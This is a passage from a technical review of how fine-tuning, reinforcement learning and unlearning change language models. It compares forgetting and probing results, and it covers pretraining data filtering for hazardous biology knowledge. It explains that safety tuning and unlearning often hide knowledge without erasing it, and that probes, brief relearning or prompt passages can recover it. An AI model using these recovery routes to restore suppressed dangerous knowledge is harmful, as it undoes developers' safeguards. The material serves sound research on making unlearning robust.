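The supervised step lowers "4", a correct answer, because the author happened to write "four". The reinforcement step raises both correct answers. The pushes on the correct answers total 0.3 in the supervised step and 0.21 in the reinforcement step, which is 0.3 times the 0.7 probability that the model already gave to being correct. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) proved this relation for a simple linear model in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*. On the same prompt, both objectives shift the balance between right and wrong in the same direction, but they affect the choice among correct phrasings differently.

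If training continues until the model is always right, imitation produces a model that writes "four" every time. The always-correct model nearest to the starting model drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions, giving "4" 86% of the time and "four" 14%. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.5 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for always writing "four". *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that policy-gradient training converges to the nearest always-correct model under idealised conditions in which every step fully fits the reweighted answers. Small steps don't quite do that. In the table they raise "4" faster than "four", so a long run could drift towards always writing "4", which is still only 0.7 bits from the starting model.

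### How much a reward can teach

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) compared how much information imitation and reward supply. If the model makes k attempts at a prompt and each earns 0 or 1, the rewards carry k·H(R) bits, where H(R) is the entropy of one reward and is at most 1 bit. Each reward carries 1 bit if attempts succeed half the time, and 0.47 if they succeed 90% of the time. The text of the attempts contains far more bits, but the model wrote it, so without the rewards it gives no guidance about the task.

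In imitation training, the loss scores every token of the demonstration without marking which ones matter for the answer, so the model has to learn the author's wording and layout along with the reasoning.

Morris and colleagues predicted that reinforcement learning should therefore need fewer trainable numbers. They tested this on GSM8K, which has 7,500 school maths problems for training, with four attempts per problem and three passes through the data. The rewards carry at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion weights, and trained only a short list of numbers. Fixed random matrices expand this list into changes to the model's weight tables, along directions already prominent in those tables.

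| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best when it trained at least a million parameters. Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, too little to store a method for solving word problems, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may only have to change the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer.

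The 13 numbers alter weight matrices throughout the network, so large values could disrupt the model a great deal. But so few numbers could hardly specify many separate facts to erase.

The results cover only mathematics, and they were weaker for Llama, another family of open models, which barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and reached 85% with about 500. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The comparison also changes the source of the text as well as the objective. A demonstration takes −log₂ π(y|x) bits to encode, so in the example above "four" takes 3.3 bits and "4" takes only 0.7. Imitation requires many bits when the text is unfamiliar to the model, and far fewer when the model might have written it anyway.

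### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on a new task affects a model's other abilities. They used reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Because a run that learns little also forgets little, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on the unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly level with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was maths.

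Forgetting followed the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models, measured only on prompts from the new task. The clearest evidence comes from a small image network that had learned to classify both digits and clothing. The researchers fine-tuned it to say whether a digit was odd or even, accepting any odd digit as an answer for an odd one and any even digit for an even one, and measured how well it still recognised clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever objective they used. For the language models, it explained 71%.

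Supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the labels were chosen to be always correct and as close as possible to what the network already answered. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained with rewards matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning. So the advantage comes from which answers the network learns to give, and imitation can achieve it too.

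Shenfeld and colleagues ran random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the fine-tuning tasks, through the base language model and two fine-tuned versions, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised fine-tuning. The two fine-tuned models had similar accuracy on the new task. The researchers compared the arrangement of the paragraphs' representations in each model, using a version of centred kernel alignment that counts only each paragraph's nearest neighbours. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

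That is a large difference, but similarity scores only compare how activations are arranged, so it doesn't show whether either model lost information about the paragraphs. In the image network, the size of the change in activations explained only 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, which makes it a poor substitute for measuring what a network has lost.

*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning changes the weights in every layer much more than reinforcement learning does. It suggests that reinforcement learning might cause more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning if it made the larger updates. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a low-precision number format that rounds tiny updates away. At higher precision,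 reinforcement learning no longer left weights unchanged, and performance was the same.

### Which features change

To find out which features fine-tuning changes, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for two models. Each feature is a pattern that helps to rebuild the activations of either model, and only a few features are active at a time. If s_base and s_tuned are the sizes of a feature's contribution to each model, its score is

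s_tuned / (s_base + s_tuned).

A score of 0 means only the base model has the feature, 0.5 means the models share it equally, and 1 means only the tuned model has it.

Two Qwen models were trained on 47,000 maths problems, once with rewards for correct final answers and once on worked solutions from a larger model. Most features in the middle layer scored near 0.5 under both objectives. Supervised fine-tuning also created many features (scores above 0.8) and abandoned a noticeable number (scores near 0), while reinforcement learning created and abandoned few. The 50 features most specific to the supervised model appeared early and mostly stayed in place, whereas the corresponding features under reinforcement learning kept changing until late in training.

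The scores on other tests differed as well:

| Model | Test | Base | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Common sense | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Common sense | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |

The last row gives the clearest evidence of hidden knowledge. The common-sense questions have five options, so the base model did no better than guessing. Rewards for maths answers are very unlikely to have taught it common sense, so it probably already had much of the knowledge but failed to use it when answering. The supervised model's fall from 77.6% to 30.1% could mean that it kept much of its knowledge but stopped using it.

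The study doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00005, fifty times the 0.000001 used for reinforcement learning, and the worked solutions came from another model. The two methods produced similar maths accuracy in the larger model but differed by nearly nine points in the smaller one. Even if a tuned model no longer uses a feature, it may carry the same information in a different pattern.

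In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) pooled activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its later training checkpoints, then learned a single dictionary of features from them. They held the dictionary fixed so that each feature meant the same thing at every checkpoint. Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. Features for arithmetic symbols, formula delimiters and the start of a new step grew stronger, while some features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

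Much of the improvement was in how the model formatted its answers. Under strict marking, which required the correct answer inside a set wrapper, the trained model scored 17.5% and the base model 5.0%. The gap was much smaller when the researchers ignored the wrapper. They then added the strengthened features to the base model's activations at layer 27, without changing its weights. Its strict accuracy rose to 19.2%, and its use of the wrapper rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, slightly above the trained model's 53.3%. Adding random directions had no comparable effect.

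A related maths model got 29 problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, but the base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. The update rule makes this likely, since an answer that the model never samples can't receive a reward. Training for another 2,000 steps improved more than presentation, as accuracy with the wrapper ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Du and colleagues didn't run supervised fine-tuning for comparison, so their results on reinforcement learning don't show that imitation would do worse. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result by another method in *Capsule Lens*. For each concept, they fitted a simple region around the activations of inputs that contain it. During reinforcement learning, most regions barely changed, and a few became tighter at particular layers.

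### The model's own text, or a smaller step

These comparisons usually change several things at once. Unlike ordinary imitation, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current answers (on-policy data) and penalises bad ones. It also often uses a lower learning rate or a penalty for moving away from the base model.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested two of these separately on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, behaved much like full reinforcement learning. When the method penalised wrong answers but took all its text from outside the model, it behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that dropping the penalty for moving away from the base model usually made little difference. Training the model to imitate answers it had written before training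 began still caused forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

Chen and colleagues also showed that reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve more old knowledge than imitation. They represented a model's answers as a bell curve that covered old knowledge and had to move to cover a new task. With a single curve, once either method had gained 0.9 on the new task, imitation had lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old region and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70. With two curves, one of which could move while the other stayed, imitation lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact. They consider two curves a better model of a language model, which can already do many things.

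The strongest challenge concerns the learning rate. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning but fell short of their target accuracy. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran Chen and colleagues' most severe case of forgetting, a Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions, with a lower rate and smaller batches. Supervised fine-tuning then matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss on other tasks. On a tool-use task, a gentler setting reduced the gain in the new skill by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points of the model's earlier performance.

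This conflicts with *RL's Razor*, which also varied the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised models of three sizes could reach high accuracy on the same chemistry questions only by forgetting a lot, while Joshi and colleagues' supervised model gained 34.6 points on the questions and lost 1.4 on tests of old abilities. The two groups used somewhat different tests of old abilities, and neither paper settles the disagreement. On-policy data still seems to make good settings easier to find. On US bar exam questions, the best supervised run gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. A method in which the model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that can see the demonstration, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

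Large, poorly targeted updates plausibly cause the damage. Unfamiliar text and high learning rates both produce such updates, and reinforcement learning as usually practised uses neither.

### Why suppressed behaviour probably remains

The update rules suggest that both objectives nearly stop acting on a discouraged answer once it is rare, even if the knowledge behind it remains. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the answer down in proportion to π(y), and reinforcement learning does so in proportion to π(y)·R̄. If the answer's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the supervised push becomes a hundred times weaker, and the reinforcement push weakens almost as much. Similarly, the gradient on v vanished once w reached zero in the two-slot example. Once the answer is rare, only the side effects of other updates can remove the knowledge behind it.

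In the reinforcement-learning runs described here, those side effects were small. Training that barely changes the representations can't have removed much from them, so a behaviour it suppresses is more likely hidden than gone. This conclusion is only probable, because these studies didn't probe for a particular suppressed fact before and after training. The distinction matters for safety tuning, which uses both imitation and reward to stop dangerous answers.

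Supervised fine-tuning could remove more knowledge than training by reward, but forgetting after it isn't good evidence of removal. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, most of the decline came in tests that require the model to write something, such as code or a worked solution. Scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense were comparatively stable, which suggests that some of the knowledge remained and the model had become worse at producing it. Multiple-choice scores can also collapse, at least at a high learning rate, as the common-sense scores of Shi and colleagues' supervised model did.

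Liang and colleagues' theory includes a case in which training removes no information, because the representations are fixed and only the readout is trained. Suppose a teacher always writes "yes" when the answer is yes but alternates between "no" and "nope" otherwise. Imitation raises the score of "yes" more than that of either alternative, partly along whatever direction the new prompts have in common. On old inputs that share that direction, "yes" can then score highest even when it is wrong. The effect disappears, on average, if the teacher has no preferred phrasing or the prompts have no common direction. Reinforcement learning avoids it if the model starts with no preferred phrasing. When the effect occurs, the model gives wrong answers on a task it had mastered. Its representations are unchanged, so restoring the old readout would bring back every correct answer.

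## Unlearning: suppressed answers and erased knowledge

In unlearning, a developer deliberately changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge, whereas the models in the fine-tuning runs above lost old abilities by accident. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples on which it should still perform well. Most unlearning objectives compute the loss from the model's answers, so training can satisfy them by bringing the readout weight w to zero and leaving b in the representation, as in the two-slot example.

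### Where each objective pushes

Here p is the probability that a model gives to an answer it should forget, and p₀ is that probability before unlearning. The last column shows how much one training step changes that answer's score, omitting the step-size factor.

| Objective | Loss on the forget set | Push on the answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p | −(1 − p) |
| Random labels | −log of the probability of another label, chosen at random | −p |
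| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) | −(1 − p)·2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β) |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Squared distance between one layer's activations and a fixed random vector | None directly |

Gradient ascent reverses the updates of ordinary training. As the probability of the unwanted answer falls from 0.9 to 0.001, the push against it grows from 0.1 to 0.999, so gradient ascent can wreck a model unless something limits it. Developers usually add an ordinary training loss on the retain set. This combination is called gradient difference for language models, and NegGrad+ is a version for image classifiers.

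With random labels, the push shrinks from 0.9 to 0.001 over the same range. NPO multiplies gradient ascent's push by a factor that starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, the factor is about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before. Both objectives nearly stop changing the model once it no longer gives the answer, regardless of what its layers still contain.

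RMU acts on a chosen hidden layer, and a second loss keeps that layer's activations on the retain set close to their original values. If the first loss reached zero, every text in the forget set would produce the same activations, and later layers could recover nothing about the text. In practice the loss stays above zero, and small differences around the random vector can still encode facts, as in the (a, εb) case.

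### What a never-trained network scores

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget whole classes. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last-layer features, using labelled images of every class, including the forgotten ones. For comparison, they trained a network from scratch without those classes. Researchers usually treat such a network as the ideal outcome of unlearning, since it has no information from those classes to retain.

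All the unlearning methods below cut the network's own accuracy on the forgotten classes to under 10%, and to under 1% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the probe's accuracy on those classes. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Never trained on the classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
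| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 56.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | 73.6% | 61.1% |

SalUn trains on random labels but changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set. SCRUB trains the network so that its outputs differ from the original network's on the forget set and match them elsewhere. UNSIR trains the network on noise designed to maximise its error on the class to be forgotten, then repairs the network by training it on the retain set.

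After random-label unlearning on CIFAR-10, the probe correctly identifies 92.5% of images of the forgotten class, nearly as many as before. It also identifies 77.4% when the network was never trained on that class, because features learned from the other nine classes help to identify the tenth and the probe learns the class from its own labelled examples. Only the 15-point difference is evidence that the network retained anything. After unlearning with NegGrad+, the probe identifies 67.1%, ten points below the 77.4% baseline, so this result is not evidence of retention.

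On CIFAR-100, the never-trained network beats every unlearned one and even the original. The test set has only 100 images of each class, so a gap of a few points may be noise, but these results don't suggest retention. The clearest evidence of retention comes from Tiny-ImageNet, where all five methods exceed the baseline by 24 to 31 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that current methods often leave forgotten classes in the representation, which their results support much better for 20 classes than for one.

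The baseline also depends on how researchers train the probe. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a probe on CIFAR-10 scored 98.2% on the original network and 45.1% on the retrained one. A baseline from one study therefore can't be used in another. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) reports the difference between the probe's scores on the unlearned and retrained networks. *Erase at the Core* (2026) describes an index that compares the same two networks using mutual information in their intermediate layers.

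Probes can also detect a topic in language models that were never trained on it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on text with the medical content filtered out. A linear probe could still separate medical tokens from others almost as well as in an unfiltered model. But it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that the filtered models mostly encode whether material is unfamiliar.

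Another solution is to train the probe without the forgotten material. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses an artificial grammar and leaves some of its rules out of the fine-tuning data. The probe is trained to identify a symbol in sequences built with the kept rules, then tested on sequences that build the same symbol with a deleted rule. A high score means that the model still represents the deleted rules in the same format as the kept ones, but a low score could just mean that the format has changed.

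### Forgetting with the readout alone

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between output and probe to what they call feature-classifier misalignment. In neural collapse, the readout's weights for each class align with that class's average features. Unlearning largely preserved this alignment for the retained classes but broke it for the forgotten one.

They also proved that if a network is fully collapsed and its average features stay fixed, gradient ascent changes the readout weights for the forgotten class to −u·μ_k, where μ_k is the average feature for that class. These weights point directly away from the class. The weights for each retained class i become proportional to s·μ_i + t·μ_k, where μ_i is the average feature for class i and s, t and u are all between 0 and 1.

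Suppose the averages of three classes, A, B and C, have length 1 and form an equilateral triangle, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The network forgets C, with s = 0.8, t = 0.2 and u = 0.5.

| Image | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The network still labels A and B correctly but never outputs C. Every image's features are unchanged, so a new readout could identify C perfectly.

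An experiment confirmed that changing the readout is enough to suppress a class. With every other layer frozen, random-label unlearning again cut accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class to zero. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 93.4%, compared with 92.9% when all the layers could change. Restoring the old readout in the network with frozen layers would bring the class back completely.

In the usual version, where every layer can change, output accuracy on the class fell to zero within the first few iterations. The probe's accuracy hardly changed for the rest of the run. The −p push in the first table predicts this result.

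*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. Unlearning barely changed the activations for a given input in the first two-thirds of the layers, but changed them sharply after that. The paper concludes that unlearning leaves the encoding of the knowledge largely intact, but its evidence is cosine similarity rather than a probe.

### Directions that the output ignores

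A language model's readout multiplies the last layer's activations R by a table of weights W and adds a constant for each token, giving every token a score. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that for some direction v, every entry of W·v equals the same number λ. Moving the activations a distance t along v adds tλ to every score, and

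exp(score_i + tλ) / Σⱼ exp(score_j + tλ) = exp(score_i) / Σⱼ exp(score_j),

because exp(tλ) appears on the top and the bottom and cancels. No output probability changes, so the readout can't use a fact stored along v.

A readout usually has far more output tokens than input activations (32,000 and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B), so the entries of W·v are unlikely to be exactly equal. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) call v ε-insensitive if every entry of W·v is within ε of the same number. They then derive separate bounds on the information in the layer and in the output.

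Let S be the sensitive fact and C the context, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far. Let Z be the next token that the model samples. For each value of S, the activations have an average position μ_S along v. Around it they vary by an amount ζ, which is Gaussian with variance τ², and ξ is the variation in all other directions. The bounds, in bits, are

I(S;R) ≥ ½·log₂(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S;Z|C) ≤ 1.44·ε²·Var(μ_S),

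where N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, which equals its variance if μ_S is Gaussian. With a variance of 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the layer holds at least 3.3 bits about the fact and the output reveals at most 0.00014. The first bound depends on the layers below the readout, and the second shrinks with ε, which depends only on the readout. A developer could therefore silence the output without touching the layer.

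The proof assumes that ζ and ξ are independent of both C and S. This is impossible in a language model without added noise, because the context fixes the activations exactly, so C and S together determine ζ. It could then be independent of them only if it never varied, but the theorem requires τ to be positive. The second bound has another problem, because once the context is fixed, the sampled token is independent of the true answer. I(S;Z|C) is therefore zero for any such model, including one that has forgotten nothing.

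Requiring independence from S alone and dropping C from the second bound repairs the theorem. The variation then comes from the many contexts in which the same fact arises, and the same proof limits I(S;Z). The assumption is still strong, since it allows the fact to shift only the average along v. The first bound also becomes vacuous for a fact with finitely many possible values, such as a year, because N(μ_S) is then zero.

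The cancellation in the softmax doesn't depend on any of this. It shows that a model can hide a fact from its readout, but not that unlearned models do so, and Reisizadeh and colleagues did not measure ε in them.

### Probing unlearned language models

They looked for the hidden facts with generative probes instead. At each layer, they attached a copy of the unlearned model's readout and trained it to generate answers from that layer's frozen activations. They trained it on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the other 20%.

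| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 questions and answers about 20 invented authors | Llama-3.2-1B | For almost every method, probes recovered more than the output revealed |
| MUSE-News | News articles and facts from them | LLaMA2-7B | Probes recovered article text at several layers, even where the output copied almost none |
| WMDP-Bio | Biology questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | Zephyr-7B | Probes recovered substantial content after three methods whose outputs scored near zero |

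One MUSE-News question was about the year a party took place. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

How successful RMU looks depends on the test. On the original multiple-choice questions of WMDP-Bio, it looked the most successful, with 31.2% accuracy compared with 42.5% for NPO. Linear probes had also found little. But the generative probes recovered more from the RMU model than from the NPO model. Unlearning can make a model fail a multiple-choice question by disturbing how it ranks a few options, which is a much smaller change than erasing the answer.

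The researchers report no probe scores for a never-trained model, so these results lack the comparison that changed the interpretation of the image-class results. The probes are also large. For LLaMA2-7B, each has about 131 million weights and trains on about 80 questions. On TOFU, the probe probably sees about 16 questions on each author before being tested on another four, so it could learn something about the authors from its own training.

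A single answer also understated how much the model still revealed after unlearning. Sampling 64 answers to each MUSE-News question gave a leakage score of 90.9 after NPO, compared with 96.4 for the original model. If knowledge appears in one answer out of 64, the model has become unlikely to state it, but the knowledge isn't strictly hidden.

### What relearning brings back

In another test, Reisizadeh and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the unlearned models on a small part of the forget set. The figures are scores for reproducing the forgotten news articles. The original model had scored 56.3.

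| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 |

Even SAM, a version of NPO meant to withstand small changes to the weights, lost most of its effect. But two of the models scored higher than the original model, so the fine-tuning must have taught them something new as well as reviving old knowledge. Without a comparison model that was never trained on the old material, the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

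Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to forget, and a second model on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs nearly matched. They trained a network with random weights the same way.

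All three networks now gave nearly identical outputs. When the researchers trained each of them on Korean, the bilingual network learned it much faster than the other two, the English-only network and the one that had started from random weights, which were about equally slow. The same thing happened when the model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. An objective on the outputs can therefore succeed almost perfectly and still leave the knowledge easy to recover. This is the strongest evidence on this point because the networks gave nearly the same answers despite their different training histories.

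Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough for a person to find the knowledge in the weights. Each two-layer network learns whether an input satisfies at least one of several clauses, where a clause is a list of variables that must all be true. The first layer's weights show which clauses the network encodes. The researchers made it forget one clause in three ways:

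- by gradient ascent;
- by subtracting a task vector, which is the change in weights that extra training on the clause produces;
- by distillation, in which a new network learns to copy the old one on data without the clause.

They then retrained each network for up to 60 passes and recorded when it again recognised 80% of the inputs that satisfy the forgotten clause. Cosine distance compares the direction of the weight vector before and after unlearning. It is 0 if the direction is the same and 1 if the two vectors are perpendicular.

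| Method | Cosine distance | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained only on the other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 9 passes | 37 passes, but 54% of runs failed |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 passes | 14 passes, but 17% of runs failed |
| Distillation | About 1 | Never | Never |

Gradient ascent had barely altered the weights, and the clause could return even when the retraining data didn't include it. During recovery, the weights moved almost entirely along the line from the unlearned weights to the original ones. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the clauses share some features, so that retraining on one restores the encoding of another.

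All three kinds of network recovered after 7 to 17 passes of retraining on the forgotten clause alone. This is a weak test because the answer to every example is "yes", so a network could succeed by always outputting "yes".

### Objectives that reach the representation

If unlearning fails because the readout can change without the features changing, one remedy is to tie the readout to the features. Gao and colleagues set the readout's weights for each class to the average of that class's features and updated them as the features changed. The network can then lower its accuracy on a class only by changing the features.

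The remedy worked best with UNSIR. For one CIFAR-10 class, the probe's accuracy fell to 31.2%, far below the never-trained baseline's 77.4%. Output accuracy on the other classes was 91.8%, about two points below the original network's. On the forgotten class it was 12.9%, so the suppression itself was less complete. With random labels, the network hardly forgot at all. It still labelled 80.7% of the images correctly, and the probe reached 85.7%. Gao and colleagues write that their methods consistently score below the never-trained baseline, but in their results only UNSIR does so in all six settings.

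At a score of 31%, the network also separates the class from the others less well than a network never trained on that class. Unlearning does not require this, and the evidence comes only from linear probes.

The other approach puts a loss on the representation. Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), by Reisizadeh and colleagues, trains generative probes at four layers to recover the forget set, and trains the model to make them fail. The objective is to minimise

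L_forget + α·L_retain − (β/n)·L_probe,

where L_forget is the NPO loss, L_probe is the total loss of the best probes at n layers, and α and β set the balance. The minus sign rewards the model when even the best probe does badly.

PARS resisted relearning better than the other methods on MUSE-News. Its score for reproducing articles rose from 0.9 to 26.8, and its score for recalling facts ended at 45.3, compared with 41.3 and 50.1 for SAM. PARS's final scores were thus 35% and 10% lower than SAM's, although the paper's text gives reductions of 61% and 19%. On TOFU, PARS started at 13.0 and NPO at 18.6, but relearning brought both to 20.4. In 64 sampled answers on MUSE-News, PARS still had a leakage score of 80.6.

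It added about two hours of training on each benchmark and used 15% to 50% more memory. On MUSE-News, it scored 41.7 on the retain set, about the same as NPO but well below the original model's 55.2.

PARS also scored unusually low on a standard test for whether a text was in the training data, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to the text's least expected tokens. On the TOFU forget set, PARS scored −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3 and −7 for the other methods. The researchers count a lower score as better forgetting. But a model never trained on the authors in that set would probably not assign the text such a low probability, so the score might reveal what the developer tried to erase. A stronger probe might also recover information that PARS's own probes missed, as happened with Song and Shmatikov's censored face representation.

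### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Lee and colleagues based a practical method on their experiment with random weights. A developer first suppresses the unwanted ability by any standard method, then trains a new network from scratch to copy the suppressed model's output probabilities. Because the new network never receives the old weights, it can learn a hidden fact only to the extent that those probabilities depend on that fact.

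On the language and arithmetic tasks, the copies relearned much more slowly than the suppressed models, in some cases nearly as slowly as a network that had never seen the forbidden material. Copies resisted relearning more when the original suppression was better. In arithmetic, training the outputs towards equal probabilities left 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the forgotten operations. RMU left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forgotten operations, and its copies were less resistant to relearning.

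Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one partway:

θ_start = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N.

Here θ stands for the weights, N is a set of fresh random weights, β scales N, and α sets the amount of damage, from none at 0 to complete loss of the old weights at 1. The damaged network is then trained to copy the suppressed one. More damage made relearning slower, but this repair training also took longer. The strongest setting matched a network retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

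The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a model that others had pretrained. With WMDP, it slowed relearning in every test but lowered the average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88%. Other methods reached a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

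### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A developer who controls pretraining can remove material before the model learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using biology as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% to 9% of the documents. Another passed some of them to a classifier that could keep harmless ones in the data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the 6.9-billion-weight models showed no loss on unrelated tests.

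The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times more than the best methods applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores on the biology questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that changes the direction of a model's activations on harmful text. The difference fits the small-network results, in which unrelated training revived a clause that gradient ascent had only suppressed.

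Filtering also removes harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* instead proposes confining the knowledge to chosen weights during pretraining and then deleting those weights, which tolerates more labelling errors than filtering.

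Rathi and Radford made filtering of training data more precise by removing single tokens instead of whole documents. They wanted the model to lose medical knowledge but keep biology, the most closely related subject. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens preserved more biology than removing documents did. After token removal, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document removal, the fraction was about 1/30.

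Resistance to relearning can look far weaker under a different measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) counted how many tokens of medical text a model with a billion weights needed before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They also tested a new method that removes medical documents from pretraining and adds one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps.

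| Method | Tokens needed | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

In one study, every unlearning method failed under further training, the strongest after 0.01% as many tokens as in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to 300 million tokens of further training. The two studies use different models and subjects, but much of the difference in results probably comes from how they measure recovered knowledge. A model may match the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer questions about their content.

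The last row of the table also complicates using relearning to test how much knowledge a network retains. The model pretrained with gradient ascent relearned about 20 times more slowly than one trained without the medical documents. The second model had nothing from those documents to retain, so the first can't have been slower because it retained less. Pretraining with gradient ascent may have left weights from which medical text is hard to learn, but Glarou and Jaggi leave the explanation to future work on the representations. Slow relearning shows that knowledge is hard to restore, which matters to a developer who releases the weights, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge remains.

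A prompt can also supply a fact that a model lacks. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their models trained on filtered data answered biology questions well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tested.

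## Safety tuning and the harmful knowledge that remains

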